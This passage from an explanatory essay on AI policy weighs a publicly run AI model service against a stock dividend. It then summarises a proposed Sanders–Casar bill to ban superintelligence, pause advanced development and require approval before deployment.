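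Unlike a dividend, such a service would give a small business cut off by its supplier an alternative and let a researcher study a model without asking its maker. That could be worth more than $1,029 a year to people trying to build something of their own. However, it would not make the private developers' newest models safer, and officials who ran it might be tempted to shape its answers. Universities or an independent public body could run it instead, as in Switzerland.

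Sanders seems to have concluded that public stock ownership was not enough. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a separate bill to regulate companies' conduct. Besides banning superintelligence and creating a new AI department, it would pause the most advanced development until federal safety rules existed, require approval before deployment, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If Congress passed both bills, the government would own half of each company whose products it had to approve.
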